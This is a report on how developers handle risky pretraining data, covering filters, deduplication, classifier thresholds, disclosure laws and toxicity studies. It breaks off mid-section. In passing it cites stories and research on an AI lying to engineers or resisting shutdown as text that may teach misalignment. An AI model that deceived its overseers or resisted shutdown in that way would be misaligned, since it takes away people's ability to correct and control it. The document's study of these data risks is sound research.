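# Treating unlike data risks as one problem in AI training

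## How training data shapes a model and what a developer can do about risky data

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a huge collection of documents, most of them from the public web, by adjusting it until it predicts them well. The choice of documents therefore determines much of what the model can later do. Some documents carry risks because they insult people, expose home addresses, belong to someone else, help with weapons, or depict machines that deceive their makers. Developers screen for all of these, often under one heading such as "harmful content". Whether one heading suits them all depends on how each kind of document affects a model and what a developer can do about it.

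### From documents to weights

Training software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave the token that actually follows a probability of p, the error (the "loss") is −log₂ p, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 6.6 bits. The model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. An algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss and adjusts them all slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. Nobody writes facts or rules into the weights by hand, and the model keeps no files of its training documents, which affect it only through these adjustments.

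Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, is by far the largest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Its pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens and used 6,144 GPUs (specialised processors) for just under four weeks, or roughly four million GPU-hours. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

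Midtraining follows pretraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for a shorter phase that mixes specialised material, such as code and mathematics, with some of the general data. Beam's midtraining used 950 billion tokens, about 4% of the pretraining total. In its first and longer part, a tenth of the mixture was old pretraining data, included to stop the model from forgetting what it had learned.

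Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, then have it produce its own answers and reward the better ones. This takes far less text than pretraining but can still require a lot of computing. Beam's main run of reward-based training used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. Developers usually train a model to refuse requests at this stage, after it has already been trained on all the pretraining text.

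### What a model can take from a document

A model can store passages from its training data word for word. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) tests for this by splitting a training text in two, giving the model the first part and checking whether it produces the second part exactly. Models can reproduce stock phrases like "the cat's out of the bag" in this way, as well as some excerpts of several paragraphs from books or articles. Repetition is the best-established cause, and a passage becomes easier to extract the more copies of it the training data contains.

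A model can also learn a fact, or an ability such as adding two numbers, that it could have picked up from many different documents. For example, it may correctly explain in new words why cats see well in the dark without being able to recite any article about cats' eyes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on invented events and found that the models learned facts better from varied documents, such as news stories and blog posts, than from bare lists of the same facts. The conditions that help a model learn facts may therefore differ from those that lead it to recite text.

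Training data can also give a model tendencies. A model trained on thousands of stories in which an AI resists being switched off will know what such stories contain, which is only knowledge about fiction. If the same model chooses to resist when told that it is an AI assistant facing shutdown, it has acquired a tendency. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that differed only in its documents about AI, and found that those documents shifted the models' choices.

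Output alone does not always show which of these is at work. A model that prints the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have seen that very line, or it may have done the multiplication. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two cases by counting bits. A model that gives a text probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language, and define what the trained model has memorized about a text x as the extra compression it offers:

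memorized bits = −log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max{p_model(x), p_ref(x)}

If the reference model gives a paragraph probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁵⁰, the trained model holds 150 bits of information about that particular paragraph. For an arithmetic problem that both models can solve, the difference in bits is close to zero.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the model could store about 29 billion bits, or about one five-hundredth of a bit per token. Such a model cannot reproduce most of its training text, but it can still reproduce a few passages very well, and which ones depends a lot on how often they are repeated in the corpus.

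### Five kinds of risky text

Toxic content is insulting, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit material, whatever its subject. An example is a forum thread in which a dozen users direct slurs at a newcomer.

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as the members' names, home addresses and mobile numbers on a tennis club's web page.

Copyrighted works are texts that someone holds the exclusive right to copy, such as a recent novel, complete, on a file-sharing site.

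Hazardous knowledge could help someone cause mass harm, though much of it is also useful in legitimate science. A virology paper on the mutations that help a virus spread between mammals is a typical example.

The last category is text that may teach a model misalignment, a tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions. Examples include a short story whose AI hero lies to the engineers to avoid being shut down, and a safety researcher's paper on how a real system might do the same.

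The novel and the club's page matter mostly because a model might memorize text from them. The virology paper slightly strengthens an ability that many other papers also contribute to, and the short story slightly strengthens a tendency. A model can learn both a vocabulary and a habit of using it from the forum thread.

### What a developer can do

Developers can change the corpus before training in several ways. Filtering removes whole documents or parts of them. Redaction keeps the document but replaces specific details, such as each phone number on a tennis club's page, with placeholders.

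Developers remove duplicate documents from training data because copies waste computation. Deduplication also makes a model less likely to recite its training data, because repetition drives memorization. Reflection AI started with 245 billion web pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. It then compared short runs of tokens to find likely near-copies and counted the edits separating the documents in each pair.

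Licensing means training on text whose owner permits it. Reflection AI dropped code files with restrictive licences. The open-source Marin project accepts only datasets that have broadly permissive licences or expressly allow training (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). One of its sources, a large code collection, also removes files when their owners opt out, so each new download may lack a few more files. These removals do not change models already trained on an earlier download.

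Other treatments keep the risky material but change what the model learns from it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried two, labelling and rewriting. For labelling, they scattered a warning tag through harmful passages so that the model came to associate the tag with such text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure drops any continuation after which the tag becomes likely. For rewriting, they had another model restate harmful pages in a safer frame. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Deleting the page would have deprived the model of a piece of history. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, point out that with labelling the model still learns the harmful knowledge, and a determined user may get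 it out.

Developers who upsample counter-examples keep the bad text in the training data and try to outweigh it. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training data.

Privacy-preserving training changes the training algorithm instead of the data. The standard form, differentially private training, caps how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to every update. As a result, the finished model is almost the same whether or not that example was in the data. The noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

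Once a model has learned something risky, the developer can try unlearning, which trains the model further to suppress that knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report* that current unlearning methods can be fragile and can damage other abilities. Alternatively, the developer can leave the knowledge in place, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and run a separate filter over requests and answers. Such filters prevent a good deal of accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. The developer can enforce them only on a model it hosts, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, and nobody can recall the copies.

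| Treatment | When the developer chooses it | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, redaction, licensing | Before each training stage | Easy to put text back by further training; hard to take out text that slipped through |
| Deduplication | Before each training stage | Easy to add copies later; hard to erase a passage the model has already stored |
| Privacy-preserving training | Before a training run | Easy to lose, through later ordinary training on the same data; impossible to add afterwards without a new run |
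| Labelling, rewriting | Before or during pretraining | Hard; the developer must retrain from the point where the altered text came in |
| Upsampling of counter-examples | Pretraining or midtraining | Moderate if confined to midtraining, which the developer can repeat |
| Unlearning | After the model has learned the material | Often easy, for the developer and for anyone else with the weights |
| Guarding the outputs | Post-training and deployment | Easy on the developer's own servers; beyond the developer's control once the weights are public |

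Adding knowledge to a model is much easier than removing it. In *DETER* (2026), a paper on keeping a domain of knowledge out of a model, a model pretrained without medical text caught up with an unfiltered one after training on a tiny amount of medical papers, about 100,000 tokens. A developer who filtered too much can therefore restore the missing knowledge, but so can a stranger who wants it. A developer who filtered too little must either use unlearning or pretrain the model again, which for a model like Beam would take another four million GPU-hours.

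Developers have some room to adjust the data during training. Reflection AI fixes the exact order of its training data before the first step, and when it changes the mixture during a run, the change affects only the data the model has not yet read. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their counter-examples by adding them in midtraining alone, which avoids a full retraining. Starting early is not always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced rewriting, labelling and examples of refusal at different points, and the best starting point depended on how the finished model generated its text.

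### Classifiers, thresholds and their errors

No team can read billions of documents, so developers who filter, label or rewrite risky data rely on classifiers to find it. A classifier gives each document a score, say from 0 to 1, for a property such as "contains weapons information". The developer picks a threshold and treats everything above it as risky. A harmless document that scores above the threshold is a false positive, while a risky one that scores below it is a false negative and goes into training like any other text.

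Suppose a corpus holds one million documents and 1,000 of them are risky. At a middling threshold the classifier catches 90% of the risky ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That sounds accurate, but 1% of 999,000 is 9,990, so the developer discards about eleven harmless documents for every risky one, and 100 risky ones still get through. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | Risky documents caught | False negatives | False positives | Risky share of everything flagged |
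|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 400 | 999 | 38% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

The classifier's recall is the share of risky documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are risky. Precision falls when risky documents are rare. Reflection AI reached 89.5% precision on one rare fault, pages where its text-recognition software had got stuck repeating itself, but this required a false-positive rate of only 0.06% on clean pages.

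Chen and colleagues compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model given written instructions did best in testing, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), but it was too expensive to run over the whole corpus. A small model that they trained on labelled examples scored 0.94 and was cheap enough to use. Adding the large model as a second step made the filter worse. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. A high test score is therefore weak evidence about what a filter will do to a corpus.

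The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Maini and colleagues run two classifiers and keep the higher score because they would rather flag too much than miss something. Flagging too much does less harm in their case because they rewrite flagged text instead of discarding it. The right threshold also depends on the kind of text. Reflection AI found that a widely used set of quality rules for web pages would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its mathematics, code and science collections, so it sorted pages by subject first and built separate filters for each. Held says Marin also uses separate quality cut-offs for code, prose and mathematics. A single threshold did not work even for these quality filters, where a mistake makes a model somewhat less useful but doesn't hurt anyone.

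## What developers' documents group together, and what the grouping assumes

A developer that sorts pages by subject before judging their quality may still use one filter for everything it calls unsafe. Outsiders can rarely tell whether one does, because most developers publish only a sentence or two about how they screen training data for harm.

### Fifty-five technical reports

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) collected many of those sentences in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They started with models that ranked well on six public leaderboards, added papers cited in those models' reports, and ended up with 55 reports, covering models from early ones such as BERT to Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic", "bias" and "hate". They defined harmful content as anything that might hurt groups vulnerable to discrimination, so the survey covers toxic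 and closely related content but not personal data, copyright or weapons.

They found eight strategies:

| Strategy | What the developer does | Models and datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Trains only on collections that researchers already trust, such as Wikipedia | 7 |
| Document seeding | Picks web pages by a rule of thumb, such as links that Reddit users upvoted at least three times | 5 |
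| Quality-based | Drops pages that a classifier finds too unlike Wikipedia, books and similar text | 5 |
| Toxicity classifier | Scores text for toxicity and drops the worst | 4 |
| Rule-based | Drops text containing words on a list | 3 |
| URL blacklist | Drops every page from listed sites | 1 |
| Human-in-the-loop | Has people choose sites or label examples | 3 |
| Safety policy | Applies the company's own policy, with little detail | 4 |
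| None mentioned | | 10 |

Five of the 37 models and datasets appear under two strategies, so the column adds up to 42.

Developers who rely on authoritative sources, seeding or quality filters pick text that resembles something respectable and expect most of the abuse to be in the rest, rather than looking for harmful text. Toxicity classifiers, word lists and lists of banned sites target harmful text, but they catch different things. A word list catches a slur in a history book and misses an insult made of ordinary words. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven such filters on the same web pages and found large differences in what and whom each one removed.

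The four entries under "safety policy" come closest to a single undefined label. Knowing that a company had such a policy does not tell a reader whether it removed harmful text. Google wrote that it had filtered harmful content out of the data for its Gemini models according to its policies. Meta's Llama 3 team, which also had a safety policy, detected toxic text but kept it, and used the detection results at a later stage.

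Ten more entries, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mention no strategy. That is weak evidence of what companies do, since a company may filter carefully and not publish the details. The survey is also a little dated. Its Claude report, for example, is from 2023.

Developers' descriptions of their data filtering have become vaguer over time. BERT's developers and their contemporaries did not consider harmful text in their data. Later teams did, and some published their methods in full. The web corpus C4, for instance, was released in both filtered and unfiltered versions, so anyone could check what the filter removed. Most newer reports follow a standard documentation template but fill it with generalities. Google's report on its Gemma models describes using rules and classifiers "to remove harmful or low-quality content". This phrase combines safety with quality, so nobody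 outside Google can tell from it which pages were removed for which reason.

### Recent documents side by side

The technical report for Beam has a one-paragraph section titled "Safety Pretraining Data Filtering", in which Reflection AI lists deduplication to limit memorization, the removal or redaction of personal data, and the removal of sexual and other "not safe for work" material. These tasks need different tools and have little in common besides the heading.

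The heading also leaves out some data risks. Reflection AI describes no pretraining filter for weapons knowledge or for text about deceptive AI, although in the same chapter it tests Beam for risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. One test covers practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. A score of 31% beats the median expert biologist, and Beam scored 61%, narrowly the best result among 13 open models. Reflection AI rates the added risk as limited because Beam does not materially change what comparable open-weight models already make possible. It promises that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", so it evidently regards its current approach as unfinished. The safety section also omits copyright, and Reflection AI instead discusses restrictive licences where it describes its code data.

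*JT-Safe* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on China Mobile's model of the same name, groups "pornography, politics, illegality, advertising, etc." under safety and describes a single filtering model that screens them all out. An advertisement for tyres is clutter, but a political essay may be lawful in one country and banned in another, and a model that has read no politics will struggle to explain an election. Feng and colleagues run a separate model for text quality, which seems the natural place to filter out advertisements.

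JT-Safe's developers also use the idea of safety when they attach background information to documents, such as date, author and source. Part of this information marks safety risks, which they infer partly from the text and partly from where it appeared. Their example of a risky source is a website of political criticism. They want the model to learn which kinds of text to handle with caution, an aim similar to that of the labelling Maini and colleagues tried. JT-Safe scored 1.79% higher on average than a Qwen model of similar size on tests of safety and trustworthiness. But the filter was only one of several changes to the training, so it is unclear from this result whether grouping the four subjects helped or hurt.

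OpenAI's documents group the same work differently for different readers. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only target it names is personal information. In the card's safety overview, OpenAI attributes part of the model's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. The card therefore treats choosing data to prevent misalignment as alignment work and removing personal information as data processing.

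OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025), a leaflet on consumer privacy, describes a first step that blocks whole sites, including personal-data aggregators and sites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material. Treating these categories alike is sensible, because a site that exists to sell home addresses or spread spam doesn't need to be reviewed page by page. Deduplication follows as a separate step, which the leaflet presents as a privacy measure and the Beam report presents as a safety measure.

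OpenAI uses a narrower label for the most serious material. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) names child sexual abuse material as a category the company filters from training data. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it also reported filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, with particular attention to biosecurity, using filters it had built for GPT-4o.

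Anthropic gives less detail. Its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". This description doesn't specify what content is filtered, and a classifier could be used to detect spam, slurs or text about nerve agents.

### One dataset, three remedies

OpenAI once described its data work in far more detail, in a 2022 post titled *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. The post concerns an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI found three problems in the same dataset and used a separate remedy for each.

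The first problem was explicit images. OpenAI trained classifiers to detect graphic violence and sexual content, starting from a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. It then had people label the pictures that would improve the classifiers most. Some were pictures that the current version had flagged, which helped reduce false positives. To find explicit pictures that the classifiers missed, OpenAI searched the dataset for pictures similar to known misses. It set the final threshold to catch nearly everything, which produced many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures were not explicit. OpenAI accepted this loss because adding material later would be easier than removing it.

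Filtering the training pictures made the model produce less explicit material, but it also worsened a gender bias. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, while one trained on filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. It suspected that the original pictures showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased.

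More filtering could not repair this, so OpenAI changed how much each remaining picture counted. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of what remains is cats. Counting every dog picture twice restores the balance. To do this without naming the categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, drawing equally from both. It then gave each picture x this weight:

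weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, such pictures are four times as common there as in the filtered set, so the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would learn broad categories of picture instead of imitating the filter. After reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1% in either direction.

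The third problem was that earlier versions of the model sometimes reproduced training pictures exactly. OpenAI generated images for 50,000 captions from the training data and found a few hundred true copies. Nearly all were simple drawings with many near-duplicates in the dataset, such as the same clock face showing different times. OpenAI therefore removed duplicates from the dataset. Comparing every picture with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the pictures into 1,024 clusters and compared only those within a cluster. In a test, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and repeating the search with five different clusterings found 97%.

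Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, about five times as much as the filter for explicit images. Human judges slightly preferred the resulting model, and OpenAI found no copied pictures when it repeated the 50,000-caption test.

None of these remedies would have worked on the other problems. A classifier for explicit content would let through every picture of a clock, and deduplication would not remove a violent photograph that appeared only once. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another, as when the filter upset the balance between men and women. Reweighting could also encourage copying, because giving a picture a weight of 4 has much the same effect as showing it to the model four times.

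OpenAI later divided the explicit category as well. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for important sub-categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

### What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content on an official form. As Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, the aim is to help people exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. The form appears in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training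 Content* (2025). California has a disclosure statute of its own, AB 2013, which it passed in 2024 for developers of generative AI. Neither uses the five categories, but both can be set against them:

| Kind of data | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | Measures to remove it, if it is illegal | No specific question |
| Personal data | Sources, including data from the provider's own users; no entry for removal | Whether the datasets include personal information |
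| Copyrighted works | Licensed datasets, respect for opt-outs, measures against unauthorised use | Whether the datasets include protected works, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Hazardous knowledge | Measures to remove it, if it is illegal, as terrorist content is | No specific question |
| Text that may teach misalignment | No specific question | No specific question |

Both laws came from concern for people with a claim on the data, so their questions focus on those claims. A virology paper in a public archive infringes nobody's rights, so a developer can complete either disclosure without mentioning how it handles such papers.

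The Commission also groups unlike risks. It gives copyright opt-outs a separate entry, but its entry for "illegal content" covers child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. It suggests blacklists, keywords and classifiers as possible measures. These can work against terrorist propaganda, which a trained reader can recognise on sight. They are much weaker against unauthorised use, because the same novel can be lawful in one company's corpus and unlawful in another's, depending on a contract that is not part of the text being classified. A blacklist of pirate sites helps with part of this problem.

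OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeatedly describes the company's data with one phrase, "filtered for quality and safety", but also uses several categories of risk. OpenAI states under copyright that its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. It also uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which sites to exclude. It lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which recognises known files by a digital fingerprint, as measures against illegal content. It volunteers, in the spaces for descriptions and comments, that it filters out some personal information. The entry on illegal content in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is a single sentence about "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

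The Commission also asks for the names of the top 10% of domains by amount of data supplied. OpenAI listed types of site, such as academic repositories and government resources. Anthropic did much the same and added that its sources include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. An author cannot tell from these answers whether either company used a particular website.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. By March 2026, only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the researchers could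 find none, including gpt-oss and several of Google's Gemini models.

The AI Accountability Lab grades summaries for transparency and usefulness. One from the small developer Pleias earned an A+ on both. OpenAI's summaries received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Google's C+ and C, Meta's C and D+, and most of Anthropic's C and D+. The largest developers are thus filling in the form but giving outsiders little useful information.

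Developers now have more reason to improve their documents. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Even strict enforcement would leave gaps, because the Commission chose not to make developers disclose the exact mix of data, to protect trade secrets.

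### Five assumptions behind a single treatment

How a document groups data risks may not match how the developer treats them. Reflection AI used different operations under one heading, and a company could describe a single filter in separate boxes on the EU form. The documents are too short to show what happens in practice. But a single treatment, such as one filter with one threshold, would suit every kind of risky data only if five assumptions held.

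One assumption is that the harm is visible in each document by itself, since a typical classifier reads one document at a time. This fits the forum thread full of slurs fairly well, but not the pirated novel, which may be identical to a licensed copy, or the clock pictures, which are harmless until the dataset holds dozens of them. Personal data can also become harmful only in combination. Suppose a tennis club's page gives a member's first name and street, and a school newsletter gives a surname, the same street and a child's class. Either page alone might not identify the family to a stranger, but the two together do.

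Filtering also assumes that less exposure means less harm. This is broadly right for recitation, as the DALL·E 2 clocks suggest, but for knowledge, the harm may fall much more slowly than the amount of text. If a corpus has a billion tokens on a dangerous subject and a filter removes 99% of them, ten million remain. That is a hundred times the amount of medical text that let the filtered model in *DETER* catch up. The comparison is rough because that model's medical papers were concentrated, whereas the documents a filter misses are scattered among trillions of other tokens. Still, removing 99% of the text may not remove 99% of the ability.

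Less exposure to bad examples could sometimes make things worse. A model that has never read a fraudulent email will be poor at warning a user about one. For a model's tendencies, the balance of good and bad examples may matter more than the number of bad ones. Tice and colleagues improved their models' choices by adding documents about well-behaved AI, which a developer who thinks only about removing data would never try.

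A filter applied just before training can help only if the harm comes through the model rather than from collecting the data. That is a fair assumption for the forum thread, because an extra copy on a company's server doesn't insult anyone. The assumption fails for child sexual abuse material, which is a crime to possess in most countries whether or not anyone trains on it. It may also fail for the novel, since a company that downloads it from a pirate site has made a copy before any filter runs. Obeying robots.txt or blocking a site works earlier, during collection. Building a filter can also hurt people, and OpenAI designed its labelling for DALL·E 2 partly so that its workers would see fewer disturbing pictures.

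A common threshold assumes that removal costs about the same usefulness everywhere. To see why, suppose that a classifier's score p is the true probability that a document is harmful. Let H be the harm that removing a harmful document prevents, and C the usefulness that the developer loses by removing a harmless one. Removing the document is worthwhile on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

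The best threshold therefore depends on the ratio of C to H. If a harmful forum post and a harmful virology paper each do 9 units of harm, and a harmless post is worth 1 unit to the model, the developer should remove posts that score above 1/10. If a harmless paper is worth 9 units, the threshold for papers should be 9/18, or one half. A common threshold of 0.1 would remove papers that are 80% likely to be harmless, while one of 0.5 would keep posts with a 40% chance of being harmful. These numbers are invented, but the effect of removing data does vary in real datasets. For DALL·E 2, removing nearly a quarter of the pictures as duplicates made the model slightly better, while removing 5% as explicit distorted how it drew women.

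Finally, the removal has to last, but an outsider can train an open-weight model on the missing material. How much this matters depends on what the developer removed. An outsider gains nothing by training a phone number back into Beam, because they must already have the number. But they need only published papers to teach virology to a model that lacks it, and the model can then answer questions about those papers.

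A model with a search tool does not need the extra training. If a user asks about a member of the tennis club, the model can open the club's page and read out the address. Redacting the training data does not prevent that, and only the club can take the page down.

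## Toxic content

Ordinary filters suit toxic content better than most other kinds of risky data, because a reader can usually recognise an insult from the text alone. But researchers who trained models with and without toxic text found that removing it has drawbacks, and filters also remove some text that isn't toxic.

### Manner and subject

Whether a text is toxic depends on how it is written, whatever its subject. People write vile posts about football, and a historian can write about lynching without insulting anyone.

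Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, built a similar distinction into a classifier for web pages. Safe pages don't involve a harmful subject, Topical pages discuss one neutrally or critically, and Toxic pages promote the harm. For example, an encyclopaedia's history of American riots is Topical, while a page that endorses terrorism is Toxic. The two pages may share much of their vocabulary. A filter with only "safe" and "toxic" classes can easily discard an article on suicide prevention because it mentions self-harm.

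Mendu and colleagues had a large language model, GPT-4o, label three million web pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Common Crawl is a largely unfiltered copy of part of the web. C4 and FineWeb are filtered versions of it that leave out, among other things, pages with hateful or sexual keywords.

| Corpus | Toxic: hate and violence | Toxic: sexual | Toxic: all subjects | Topical: all subjects |
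|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

In C4 and FineWeb, Topical pages outnumber Toxic ones by about three to one, so a filter that can't tell them apart may discard more useful text than harmful text. The keyword lists seem to have removed a lot of pornography but had no visible effect on hate.

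Mendu and colleagues judge a page by its intent, so their Toxic class covers more than what is usually called toxic content. It includes false health advice and even a polite guide to credit-card fraud. The hate and sex columns come closest to measuring how a page is written, and together they account for at most 2.4% of pages in Common Crawl.

### Hard cases

A judge in a workplace harassment case may have to quote slurs to explain the ruling. The judgment then contains toxic sentences, but it is Topical because the judge isn't insulting anybody. Classifiers often get such pages wrong. Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels, and most of its false positives were pages that only reported hateful or violent incidents. Measured against those labels, 92% of the pages it flagged as toxic sexual content were flagged correctly, compared with only 59% of those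 it flagged for hate and violence. It also missed more than half of the hateful or violent pages.

A survivor's account of abuse is harder to classify because it may be explicit and full of rage but degrades nobody. A developer has to decide whether explicit detail is enough to make a text toxic. A filter that removed every such account would leave the model with clinical writing about abuse and little information about how survivors describe it.

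Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked for this sort of conflict by having two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the web and say what harm might follow from keeping or removing each one. The students gave first-person testimony as one reason to keep text, in 16 sentences, and hate speech or discrimination as one reason to remove it, in 14.

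The definition is hardest to apply to reclaimed words. Some gay and transgender writers, and speakers of some dialects, describe themselves with words that would be slurs from a stranger. Whether their use is hostile depends on who is speaking to whom, which a single sentence may not show. One sentence in the audit, apparently from a film review, used such a word to praise a lesbian character. Automated systems flagged it, but the students would have kept it.

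Overall, the students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged. This is a poor estimate of the filters' normal error rate, because the researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them. There were also only two students, and they disagreed on 15% of the sentences. Some of the filters' mistakes are still clear. For example, one classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

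### What removing toxic text does to a model

A pretrained model sometimes continues harmless text with toxic content. Mendu and colleagues had six pretrained models continue openings from web pages, and about 12% of the openings that were not Toxic became Toxic with the continuation. They cut each opening at the point where a toxic continuation was most likely, so the rate in normal use should be lower.

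The obvious remedy is to train on less toxic text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, which is old but still useful. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age, subject matter, quality or toxicity of the training data. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a service trained on people's ratings of forum comments. It scores text from 0 to 1 for being profane, insulting or threatening. They removed every C4 page above a chosen score, trained a model on the rest, and compared it with a model trained on all of C4.

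| Pages removed from C4 | Data left | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| The least toxic pages (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7 |

The models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. This is a loss because companies use language models to moderate forums. The models best at recognising toxicity were trained on a corpus from which the *least* toxic pages had been removed.

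The weaker question answering may come partly from having less data, since the strictest filter removed 39% of the corpus. But quantity can't explain everything, because removing the most toxic 5% of pages made the models slightly worse, while removing the least toxic 8% made them better. Longpre and colleagues also examined the Pile, a corpus that includes many books. The books scored high on quality but had more profanity and sexual content than any other source, so a strict toxicity filter removes a lot of good fiction.

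In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) controlled for the amount of data in a much smaller experiment on stereotypes. They trained small models on a corpus of about 100 million words, in which about 3% of the sentences were toxic, and measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype. Removing the toxic sentences reduced this bias but slightly weakened the models' language skills. Removing the same amount of harmless text did not reduce the bias as much, so the models had learned some of their stereotypes from the toxic sentences.

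Trhlik and colleagues also rewrote the toxic sentences. This slightly improved the models' language skills but hardly reduced the bias, perhaps because a polite sentence can still express a stereotype, such as that women can't do maths.

### When some toxic text helps

Longpre and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to act as assistants. Developers now do extensive post-training before release, so what matters to most users is how toxic a model is afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic pretraining text might make it easier to reduce a model's toxicity during post-training.

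They had a geometric reason to think so. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If v_i is the direction of concept i, with length 1, Li and colleagues define the concept's entanglement as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

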